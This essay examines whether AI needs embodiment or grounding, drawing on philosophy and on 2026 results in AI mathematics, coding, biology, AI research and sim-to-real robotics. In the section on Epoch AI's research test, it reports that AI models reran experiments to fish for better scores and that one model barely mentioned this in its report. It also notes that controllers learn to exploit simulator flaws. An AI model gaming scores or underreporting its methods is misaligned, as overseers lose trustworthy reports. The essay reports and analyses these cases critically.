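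Language models have made half of this look right. Programs now prove theorems, while Brooks (2025) argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands well. But language models never went through the stage of moving about and surviving, which was supposed to come first. A defender of Brooks can reply that the models learned from text written by people who had. That's true, but the claim that somebody needed a body at some point is much weaker than the claim that each intelligent system needs one.

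Alan Turing made a similar misjudgement about language. Brooks recounts that in 1948 Turing thought learning languages depended too much on "sense organs and locomotion" to be feasible for a thinking machine. Turing recommended games and code-breaking instead because they need little contact with the outside world, and he was right about games.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus offered a different argument for the body. People ride bicycles and read faces without being able to state the rules they follow, so programmers can't write those rules down. This was a serious problem for the hand-written programs of the 1960s and 1970s, but a trained network doesn't need anyone to state the rule. A related worry is that the world is continuous and far richer than any string of symbols. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, answer it with the sampling theorem,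 by which one can reconstruct a signal exactly from separate measurements if

$$f_{\text{sampling}} > 2 f_{\text{max}}$$

where $f_{\text{max}}$ is the highest frequency in the signal. People hear up to about 20,000 cycles a second, so a CD's 44,100 samples a second are enough. This disposes of the idea that digital data must miss something because it comes in steps. It is no help when nobody put a microphone in the room, and much of what a cyclist's body picks up has never been recorded in any form.

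### Whether a simulated body counts

On the strictest view, an emulated body in an emulated world is still just a disembodied algorithm. The standard example is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. It had a simulated arm and a tabletop of simulated blocks, and it took instructions in typed English. If told to pick up a red block with a green one on top, it would move the green one first. The program was remarkable for its time, but Winograd later concluded that this approach would not lead to a real understanding of language.

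The argument for the strict view is that every emulation simplifies the world. Its maker has to know in advance which features matter, whereas a physical robot is subject to all the laws of physics without anyone having to specify them. A robot can also use its arm to measure length and the load on its motors to measure effort. Measurements like these could end the chain of definitions.

SHRDLU is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Its picture of the blocks and the blocks themselves were the same data, so it could never misperceive anything. Brooks complains that AI programs of the period had perfect perception and perfect action. The virtual rodent, by contrast, had to identify its task from camera images and could get that wrong.

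Physical exactness can't be essential either. If every object in the world sat on an invisible grid with a spacing of a hundredth of a millimetre, no child would notice, and it's hard to believe that this would stop the child from learning to think. A robot's body also differs from a human one in many ways. If understanding people required a body under the same physical constraints as theirs, robots would fail along with simulations, and people who have never walked would have trouble understanding the word "walk". The strict view is right that a simulator contains only the regularities its makers included. This limits what a mind inside it could learn about our world, but it doesn't rule out a mind inside it.

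Many researchers who use the term "embodied AI" have simulated bodies in mind. In Quanta Magazine's 2022 article *By Exploring Virtual Worlds, AI Learns in New Ways*, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who created the image collection ImageNet, says embodiment means interacting with an environment, not "the body itself". The article describes a system that learned to detect objects in pictures nearly 12% more accurately by interacting with them in a virtual home. An agent with a simulated GPS and compass reached given coordinates in unfamiliar buildings more than 99.9% of the time. Success rates were still around 30 to 40% for instructions such as going past the kitchen to fetch the glasses from the bedroom.

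Two groups also examined the activity inside such networks. Networks trained in simulated bodies had fewer neurons active at a time than networks trained on still pictures, and in one comparison their activity was closer to that of a mouse's visual cortex. Grace Lindsay, who led that comparison, pointed out that the networks had learned completely different tasks, so the tasks rather than the bodies might explain the difference.

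In 2021 Agrim Gupta and colleagues at Stanford studied body shape by evolving a population of "unimals", simulated creatures with a sphere for a head and varying jointed limbs. According to Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* (2021), each run began with 576 different bodies, all with the same senses, type of network and learning method. Each creature learned to cross flat or rough ground, and some also had to push a block to a target. It then competed against three others, and the winner produced one offspring with a single change to its limbs or joints, which had to learn from scratch. A run ended after 4,000 bodies, by which time the survivors had about ten generations of ancestors.

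The team then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained them from scratch on eight new tasks. Bodies that evolved on rough ground did better than those that evolved on flat ground, and bodies that evolved while moving a block over rough ground did best. After ten generations, the most successful bodies learned the original task in half the time their earliest ancestors needed. Since the learning method never changed, the improvement must have come from the bodies. A creature with a wide stance, for example, has less to learn about balance.

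This is good evidence that the right body makes bodily skills easier to learn, which is useful to robot designers. But it has no bearing on whether a system needs a body to learn algebra, because all the tasks involved moving a body.

### Words defined by other words

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, gave the regress that worried Brooks its usual name and illustrated it with a Chinese dictionary that explains every word in Chinese. Someone trying to learn the language from it would look up a word, find other symbols, and look those up in turn without ever reaching a meaning. Learning Chinese this way would be difficult even for someone who already had a language and could guess, as code-breakers do, what people are likely to write about. Harnad thinks it's impossible for a learner with no first language, and adds in a footnote that having all of Chinese literature wouldn't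 help.

Harnad's solution is to ground a small number of words in perception and build the rest from those. Suppose a system has learned to recognize horses and stripes by sight. It can then learn the word "zebra" from a sentence saying that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognize the first zebra it sees. He suggested neural networks for the perceptual part because they are good at finding the features that distinguish horses from everything else.

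Harnad's scheme does not require a body that can move. He sets motor skills aside in the paper, though he expects them to matter too, so his argument is mainly for sensors. A fixed camera, with someone to correct its labels, would provide much of what the scheme needs.

In another footnote, Harnad writes that symbol grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem only for people who want to model the mind. If ungrounded symbols produce all the performance an engineer wants, the engineer has no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. He suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, but that's a prediction we can test task by task.

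Harnad took the problem partly from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching shapes to other shapes. People pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out perfect answers. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so Searle concludes that following a program can't be enough for understanding. Some object that the whole room understands. Searle answers that he could memorize the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not know what any of the Chinese meant.

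Searle doesn't think a body would give a computer understanding, even though the room in his Chinese room argument has no view of the outside. Some of his critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and legs, which they said would then have real understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes his answer, which puts the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those the man in the room passes out drive the motors, but he doesn't know that and shuffles shapes exactly as before. Lee (2002), in *The Robot Reply*, quotes Searle's conclusion that such a robot has "no intentional states at all", that is, no states that are about something.

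If Searle is right, sensors and actuators don't give a machine understanding, and his argument counts against Herbert as much as against a language model. His objection is compatible with building simulated animals, though. He says he doesn't object to using computers to formulate and test hypotheses about the mind, which is what most builders of simulated animals do.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the idea to language models. In their version, two English speakers stranded on separate islands talk through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and, knowing nothing about life on land, learns the statistical patterns of the messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It manages small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with only some sticks.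 The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

The octopus story has turned out to be a poor forecast of what systems trained on text could do. A current language model can give sensible advice about bears because people have written a lot about them, while the octopus had only two castaways' conversations to learn from. Part of the story still holds, because neither the octopus nor the language model can tell whether the stick on this particular beach is rotten. They lack information about the beach, which a photograph would supply.

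### What text alone can supply

The relations among words carry a surprising amount of structure, which partly explains how a system could learn about the world by following definitions from word to word in Harnad's dictionary. For example, given the distance between every pair of a hundred towns on a plain, 4,950 numbers in all, anyone can reconstruct the map even if meaningless codes replace the towns' names. The distances leave open only the map's position, its orientation and whether it is a mirror image. Learning where three of the towns are, provided they aren't in a line, determines where all the others are.

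Text is full of indirect evidence of this kind. People mention neighbouring towns together and complain about how long the drive took. Ma and Narayanan cite work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models form internal representations of space and time, and that a city's approximate location can be calculated from these with a simple formula. So Harnad's footnote about Chinese literature was probably too pessimistic. A large enough body of text gives the shape of the map, and a small amount of contact with the world might be enough to match that map to the real world.

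Some parts of the map are much less accurate than others. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu, Yingying Peng and colleagues compared how people and language models rate about 4,400 words. The human ratings came from two surveys, with 829 and about 3,500 participants. Some of the ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is. Others covered how strongly people experience a thing through sight, touch, smell and other senses, or which parts of the body they use when dealing with it.

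The models agreed with people most on the ratings unrelated to the senses, less on the sensory ones and least on those for bodily actions. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the ratings connected with vision. We would expect this pattern if text conveys some features of human concepts much better than others, and if a missing sense can be added without a body. But the study measured only how closely a model's ratings resemble ours. A model could differ from people on which muscles a word brings to mind and still be excellent at guiding bicycle repairs by email. It could also match our ratings perfectly without having any states that are about anything.

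The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière address that last question in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish five meanings of grounding and argue that only one, referential grounding, determines whether an internal state is about something in the world. On the type of theory they favour, the state must carry information about the thing and must have been selected because it does. A heart is for pumping because pumping is why hearts persisted, and a state in a frog's brain can be about flies for a similar reason.

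They think text-trained models can meet both conditions. After training a model on text, developers usually adjust it according to which answers people prefer. If raters prefer true answers, this adjustment favours internal states that track the facts and gives those states the function of tracking them. They argue that predicting text may be enough by itself in limited domains, since tracking how things are can be the best way to predict what people write. They conclude that neither a body nor extra senses are necessary or sufficient for grounding.

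The first of these arguments depends on what the raters reward. If they reward answers that sound right, the selected function may be to please raters, and truth matters only when it pleases them. Silver and Sutton make this complaint about raters judging recipes that nobody has baked. The second argument seems stronger, because a chess position or a street map constrains the text about it regardless of what anyone prefers.

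### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan, of the University of Southern California, set out to show that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent meanings based on things outside the symbols, and embodiment as "spatial presence in the physical world". They count anything with all of the following properties as intelligent:

| Property | Does it need grounding? | Their reason |
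|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes | Symbols alone don't rank one state of affairs above another |
| Prediction | No | Language models predict text from its statistics |
| Understanding of causes | Yes | The agent has to act and get consistent feedback |
| Learning from experience | Yes | The agent needs to know which results were good |

They argue that none of the four needs a physical body. Programs have mastered chess and Go by trial and error in purely digital environments. Language models have improved by training on their own answers after a verifier (a procedure that checks whether an answer is right) filtered out the wrong ones.

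Their argument that intelligence doesn't need a body is stronger than their argument that it needs grounding. By their definition, having all four properties is enough for intelligence, so if one system without a body has all four, intelligence doesn't need a body. To show that intelligence requires grounding, they would also need to show that nothing can be intelligent without at least one of the three properties that depend on grounding. They say that prediction alone wouldn't satisfy any of the five established definitions of intelligence they examine. That's plausible, but it doesn't prove that no other combination of properties could make something intelligent without grounding.

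The definition is also very broad. It covers a small program that learns noughts and crosses by trial and error and records what each move leads to, because the program has a goal, predicts, learns what its moves cause and improves with experience. Few people would call that program intelligent. Other definitions give other answers. One of the five, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, measures the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", and a system that can't cope with any physical environment has a narrower range than one that can. Brooks prefers to say that intelligence is the sort of thing humans do most of the time, which includes a lot of walking and handling objects. Anyone who starts from that description will find it obvious that intelligence needs a body, so part of the dispute is about what the word means.

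The premise about causes is too strong, since a system can learn how to experiment from recordings of other people's experiments. Ma and Narayanan also say that interaction solves the problem of the Chinese room, because feedback from the world gives the program an understanding of causes. Searle considered this proposal in 1980 and rejected it. Ma and Narayanan may still be right, but they don't respond to his objection.

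Ma and Narayanan's notion of embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world is also a problem, because a server in a rack has that too. They reply that the server's hardware doesn't matter, because one could run the same computation on a different machine. But one could also move a robot's control program to a different chip, and the robot would be no less embodied. The robot differs from the server in having sensors and motors, not in taking up space.

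They concede that AI will probably arise first from embodiment, because building a rich and consistent simulated environment is so difficult, and that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. They may well be right about physical intuition. But the broader forecast fits poorly with their own example of a bodiless intelligence, a language model that earns money online with a person to help with chores it can't do itself. That model doesn't need anyone to build it an environment, because the internet already exists. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are language models that work with text, code and images, so the forecast was wrong under any definition of intelligence broad enough to include them.

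What remains of the argument is that, for most practical purposes, a system needs something independent of itself that can show it to be wrong, and this needn't be physical. A proof checker grounds AlphaProof in Ma and Narayanan's sense, since the program's own assessment of a proof doesn't affect the checker's result. But the checker only tests what follows from rules that were there from the start, and it supplies no new information about things in the world, such as mangoes. A defender of the case against sealed systems can therefore accept that AlphaProof is grounded and still say that it has no contact with the world. The second premise, that useful work needs such contact, then fails for mathematics but holds for fruit-picking.

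### What the fly's sugar neurons are about

The taste neurons in Eon's fly respond consistently to simulated sugar, which is outside the brain model. By Ma and Narayanan's definition, they are probably grounded in the simulator. Yet the fly, which has no hunger and can't learn, has almost none of the four properties. Ma and Narayanan write that embodiment, virtual or physical, is sufficient for intelligence. They may mean that it provides a sufficient environment, since Eon's fly has a body and would otherwise be a clear counterexample.

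It is harder to say whether the neurons' activity is about sugar. A programmer could rename the sugar "warmth" and redraw the banana as a lamp, and every number in the brain model would stay the same. Nothing that happens while the program runs makes the activity about sugar rather than warmth. For a living fly, relabelling can't remove the difference, because the fly starves without sugar.

The best argument that the simulated neurons represent real sugar relies on evolutionary history. Evolution shaped the original circuit because flies that responded to sugar fed better, and the simulation copies that circuit. A photocopied map of Paris is still a map of Paris, even if nobody ever takes it there. By the same reasoning, the copied neurons would represent real sugar even though they never come into contact with it.

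The digital sphinx makes this less convincing. Its worm neurons evolved to respond to things like touch and chemicals in a worm's surroundings, but in the sphinx they receive the joint angles of a fly's legs. It would be strange to insist that they are still about chemicals. When a state's origin and its present use conflict, present use seems to matter more. The taste neurons in Eon's fly now respond to a label in a program, so it is more natural to say that they are about simulated sugar or, if one agrees with Searle, about nothing.

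The hobby robot with the fly nervous system already sends readings from real motion sensors to its balance neurons. In an afternoon, a builder could fit a chemical sensor to one of its feet and connect it to the taste neurons in the same way. The activity of the taste neurons would then depend on real sugar, without any change to the brain model. Searle would see no important difference. Harnad would want to know whether the robot could reliably tell sugar from salt, which is also all that would matter to someone who wanted it to find spilled sugar on a kitchen floor.

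## What AI without physical senses has achieved, and where it needed experiments

The second premise of the case against sealed systems is that useful work needs new information about the world and a way to act on it. Mathematics is the obvious place to look for counterexamples, because a program can search for proofs without a sensor, and in 2026 such programs found many proofs.

### Proofs by the hundred

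On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the model mostly worked from a single prompt and used about three hours of computing for each solution.

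One of the results concerns prime numbers. According to the Riemann hypothesis, certain zeros of the zeta function all have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. It follows that the number of primes below $x$ differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$, or about $10^{14}$ when $x$ is $10^{16}$. The full hypothesis lowers this bound to roughly $x^{1/2}$, or $10^8$ for the same $x$. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with the help of the company's model Claude.

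Neither proof required anyone to measure anything, because the rules of arithmetic already determine where the primes are.

This work may still have little practical use. Another of OpenAI's results lowers the exponent for multiplying large grids of numbers from about 2.37 to 2.25. For grids with 10,000 rows and columns, that suggests about a third as many steps. But this estimate ignores constant factors, and thezvi reports that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. Leech and colleagues also see no practical use for the result on zeta. If being useful to mathematicians is enough, though, these results already cast doubt on the premise that AI without physical senses can't be useful.

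### What a proof checker contributes

Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to check a proof for gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Nobody could read the whole proof, but the organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker and announced "full confidence" in it.

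A checker like this makes an unreliable author much more valuable. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of a hundred, and the attempts are independent. A single answer from it is nearly worthless. With a perfect checker, 500 attempts will produce a correct and recognizably correct answer with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. If $p$ is the chance that an attempt is right, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

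$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With $p$ at 1% and $f$ at 5%, only about 17% of the accepted answers would be right. Real attempts also aren't independent, because a model that lacks a necessary idea may fail all 500 times. Still, the example shows why the research group Epoch AI requires formal proofs in one of its tests of mathematical ability. Other ways of checking answers to research problems accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, whereas with Lean "an accepted proof is a proof".

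The same problem has occurred in human mathematics. According to Anthropic, a prize announced in 1908 for proving Fermat's Last Theorem attracted 621 wrong proofs in the first year, and people had to find the mistakes by hand.

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release were checked with a Lean proof. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch, a site that follows withdrawn papers, the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Thezvi reports that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, some only to clarify a hypothesis or fix a citation. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be right or repairable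 but is worried about the unchecked majority. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve.

Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but not that this statement is the one people care about. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof attached. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably correct, but Lean never checked the argument in the paper.

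The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also covers simpler mistakes. It tells authors to make sure that the file with the main theorem is checked, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, because anyone who may add axioms can add the theorem itself as one and "prove" it in one line.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Claude agents used the proof checker Lean throughout their work on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic published in 2026. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and mathematicians expected that translating the proof into Lean would take years. Dozens of agents did it in 11 days, in 13 million lines.

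The agents shared a chart of theorem statements showing which ones depended on which. An agent would pick a statement, prove it, and submit the proof to Lean, and others could then build on it without rereading it. The finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each were 99.9% likely to be right, independently of the rest, the chance that they were all right would be

$$0.999^{29500} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-13}$$

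Even an author who rarely makes errors could not finish such a project without something to catch them as they occur. At the end, a separate program confirmed that the theorem the agents had proved matched the statement in Lean's standard library.

Lean could check whether a step was valid, but the agents also needed a good way to decide which step to try next. In the early attempts they had Lean, but they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that maintained the chart.

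The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports the reaction of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to do the same job. He said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, since everyone already knew the theorem was true, but a great deal about what computers can now check. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof, so the result is evidence that AI can do enormous amounts of careful work without physical senses, but not that it can come up with ideas like Wiles's. The zeta result is better evidence of originality.

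### Code that has something to match

Programmers often have a weaker kind of verifier, a test suite, which runs a program on many inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. AI Central's *Self-Improvement* describes the developer Theo Browne's attempt to have Claude rewrite the compiler for TypeScript, a widely used programming language. A compiler translates code into something a computer can run. The new version has 1.3 million lines, took two weeks, and cost about $24,000. It passes all 181,711 tests carried over from the original, though Browne has never read the code.

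Those tests aren't a random sample of everything people do with the compiler, and the agent was working to pass them. If they were a random sample, passing all of them would put the failure rate below about 1 in 60,000 with 95% confidence, but the true rate could be a good deal higher. Unlike Lean's kernel, which checks a proof that covers every case, a test suite checks only examples. An earlier attempt with a different AI system cost more than $420,000 and reached only about 84% compatibility, which again suggests that a good verifier doesn't guarantee success.

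Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games have a stricter test. Game companies normally sell only the finished program, so volunteers used to spend years working out source code that would produce it. By October 2026 they were handing much of this work to AI agents. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits agents because the result can be checked automatically against the original. In the strictest version of this check, the hobbyist compiles the rebuilt code and compares the result with the original program byte by byte. A perfect match proves that the new code produces the same game, but not that it is the code the original programmers wrote, because different source code can compile to the same bytes.

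Here the agent needs only a copy of the game. It couldn't have deduced the game, which is a fact about the world, but once the file is on the computer, the agent doesn't need to sense anything further.

### When the answer is in a cell or a lung

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence against viruses that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. The agents had no laboratory. They found something hard to notice in data that other people had collected with sequencing machines over many years.

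In early October, nobody yet knew what the enzymes did. A database search can show that a stretch of DNA resembles the gene for a known enzyme, so the enzyme it encodes may do a similar job. To find out, somebody has to make the enzyme and test it. If the records leave two possible functions equally likely, the data-processing inequality implies that another 21 hours of searching the same records won't show which is right.

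People also dispute how much of the discovery was Claude's. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times reported that Anthropic had already said it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. The dispute affects who gets credit and how independent the agents appear to have been, more than whether the enzymes exist.

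Drugs found with AI take much longer to check. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug it had found with AI to treat scarring of the lungs. Phase 3 is the large trial that normally comes before approval. Insilico says the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

A faster computer would hardly shorten this. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four of them in trials that have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. If AI made everything else a hundred times faster, development would still take

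$$4 + \frac{6}{100} = 4.06 \text{ years}$$

That would be an enormous improvement, but the trial would then take up nearly all the time. AI could perhaps reduce the number of wasted trials by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. But the claim that the drug works is a prediction until somebody gives it to patients and measures their breathing.

Engineering has cases in between. AI Central also describes Atomic Machines, a company that uses techniques from language models to explore materials and shapes for tiny devices. A chain of 13 automated machines then builds the devices. The company's first product is an electrical switch rated to carry 150 amperes continuously. Building and testing a switch takes far less time than treating a patient, so a design system with access to such a factory could learn from many more mistakes. It would still need those physical tests, because reading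 can't replace them.

### Slow, costly and noisy feedback

AI research is done on computers and needs no physical laboratory. If AI lacked only physical senses, it should be as good at AI research as it is at mathematics.

AI Central reports that ASI-ARCH, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ran 1,773 experiments by itself and found 105 new designs for one component of language models that matched or beat the best known designs. The experiments took 20,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), or about 11 hours each, so the system could run enough of them to succeed even if most failed.

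*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, on which AI did badly. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. The standard was a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that invention or had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and could try an idea, read the score and try again.

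OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by reusing older methods it knew. Its method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for that and excluded gains from rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the best scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reran experiments in the same way, and its method didn't improve performance. It wrote that it was doing the reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and barely mentioned them in its report.

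This trick works because the scores are noisy. If a method is worthless and its score varies randomly from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The trick doesn't work on Lean, which rejects a bad proof every time it is submitted. The agents in Epoch's test had a complete feedback loop, but the feedback took a lot of resources to get and was easy to misuse.

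Noise is only part of the explanation. Two newer models didn't match the human paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, tried to implement the paper's method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The test *ResearchGym* (2026) gave an older agent, based on GPT-5, the data and scoring programs from published papers but withheld the papers' main ideas. The agent beat the existing methods in only one of 15 runs. A score to work towards helps, but a researcher also needs good ideas and the patience to find out why one isn't working.

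Other research has no score. Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and a budget of $3,000 for each. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents had read the literature, run hundreds of experiments and written up their papers without help, but they were poor at deciding which idea deserved a week's work and when to abandon one.

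AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on low-quality or synthetic data. Synthetic data is made up by a person or generated by a program, so an idea may fail on it because of how the data was made. The agents treated these small, artificial tests as if they were tests in the real world, even though they had access to the open web and spent less than half their money.

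Automated reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The human reviewers knew that the papers came from AI and may have preferred their own approach to the question, so their scores could be somewhat harsh. I doubt that correcting for this would turn two clear rejections into acceptances.

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan return to this point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. OpenAI's account of its own research fits this. Its agents now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person several days, but they seldom did high-level planning, and people set the priorities and judge the results (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone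 on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The gap has two possible explanations. Agents may do worse on open-ended tasks because nothing corrects them while they work. Or they may do worse because developers can most easily train models by trial and error where a computer can mark the answers, so the models have had more useful practice at mathematics and code. Epoch's test somewhat supports the second explanation, since the agents there had a score and still failed. Under either explanation, giving the agents a robot arm would not have helped.

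### Contact through other people

A defender of the premise can object that none of these systems was cut off from the world. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and the enzyme search used measurements of real organisms. People chose the theorem for the Claude agents to prove and, according to Anthropic's technical report, also wrote the theorem's one-line statement in Lean, but no other mathematics or code.

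A new result can still rely heavily on earlier work. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier batch of OpenAI's results, and OpenAI said in its press release that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, and OpenAI has since changed the wording.

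The objection is right that the systems' abilities came from training, without which they would not have proved anything about zeta. But the premise has to be about information beyond what was built in, and the proofs needed none. Similarly, a mathematician who has read widely and then works for a year in a windowless room has had plenty of contact with the world, but we wouldn't say that the year's work depended on observing the world during that time.

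The defender could instead count Lean as part of the world. The premise would then be that useful work needs a source of correction suited to the question, which is a weaker claim but a much more plausible one. The source can be a proof checker for a theorem or the original file for a rebuilt game, but for rentosertib it has to be patients. A source suited to one question can also be useless for a closely related one. For example, Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the accompanying paper explains it.

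The correction doesn't always have to reach the system, either. If a model suggests ten enzymes and a biologist tests them, the model can be useful even if it never receives the results, although it will keep making the same mistakes. The biologist does the sensing and acting in the model's place. This works well when there are ten suggestions and a month to test them, but a machine carrying a full cup across a room needs corrections many times a second and has to get them through its own sensors.

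## Carrying skills from a simulator into the real world

A robot needs sensors to carry a full cup across a room, but it can learn to walk in a simulator. Engineers can train its controller there, where thousands of copies practise at once and falls do no damage, then load the finished controller into the robot. If this works, a simulator can be a good source of skills, which casts doubt on the third premise of the case against sealed systems, that such skill does not carry over to the world by itself.

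### Causes of the reality gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between how well the same controller does in the simulator and in the world. Engineers mostly care about the performance gap. A controller that can walk on many kinds of floor may do equally well on a simulated floor and a real one, even if the simulation of the floor is very inaccurate.

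When a robot hand grips a mug, its fingertips deform a little and may alternate between sticking and slipping. To save computing time, simulators usually model this as a few points of contact between rigid objects, with a simple rule for friction. A grip that holds in the simulator may therefore fail on a real mug.

Many simulators also assume that a motor delivers the requested force immediately. Real motors lag, their gears have some play, and a low battery reduces the force available. The manufacturer's software may filter the commands in ways that the robot's owner can't inspect. If a robot's hand moves at 2 metres per second and a correction takes 30 milliseconds to get from the camera to the fingers, the hand travels 6 centimetres before the correction takes effect.

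The camera also adds errors. Real lenses produce flare, and depth cameras lose data around the edges of objects. Simulators often represent such faults as random noise of a fixed size, which a controller can learn to average out. But averaging doesn't help with a reflection that makes the mug's handle appear in the wrong place for as long as the robot looks at it.

Simulators usually leave out wear, heat and lost radio messages. They also tend to leave out the safety systems that slow or stop a real robot, so a controller may have had no training with them.

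Training can make these errors matter more, because reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour that works only because of the simulator's mistakes. If a simulated foot sinks slightly into the floor and the program pushes it out too hard, a controller may learn to use the extra energy to hop along, which would not work on a real floor.

### How much a small error can cost

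The simulation lemma, a standard result, bounds the error in a simulator's estimate of a controller's score. Suppose the controller earns a reward between 0 and $R$ at every step, and a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The value of a state is the expected total of these discounted rewards, so it can't exceed $R/(1-\gamma)$.

Write $P$ for the real probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under this controller, $\hat P$ for the simulator's version, and $r$ for the rewards, which are the same in both. The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the robot goes next:

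$$V = r + \gamma P V \qquad\qquad \hat V = r + \gamma \hat P \hat V$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$V - \hat V = \gamma P (V - \hat V) + \gamma (P - \hat P)\hat V$$

Let $d$ be the largest difference between $V$ and $\hat V$ in any state. Multiplying by $P$ only takes averages, so the first term on the right is at most $\gamma d$. For the second term, suppose that the simulator's errors in the probabilities from any state add up to at most $\varepsilon$, ignoring their signs. Since the probabilities must still sum to one, at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability is in the wrong place. The worst that can happen is that it belongs in a state worth $R/(1-\gamma)$ and the simulator puts it in a state worth nothing, or the reverse. Therefore

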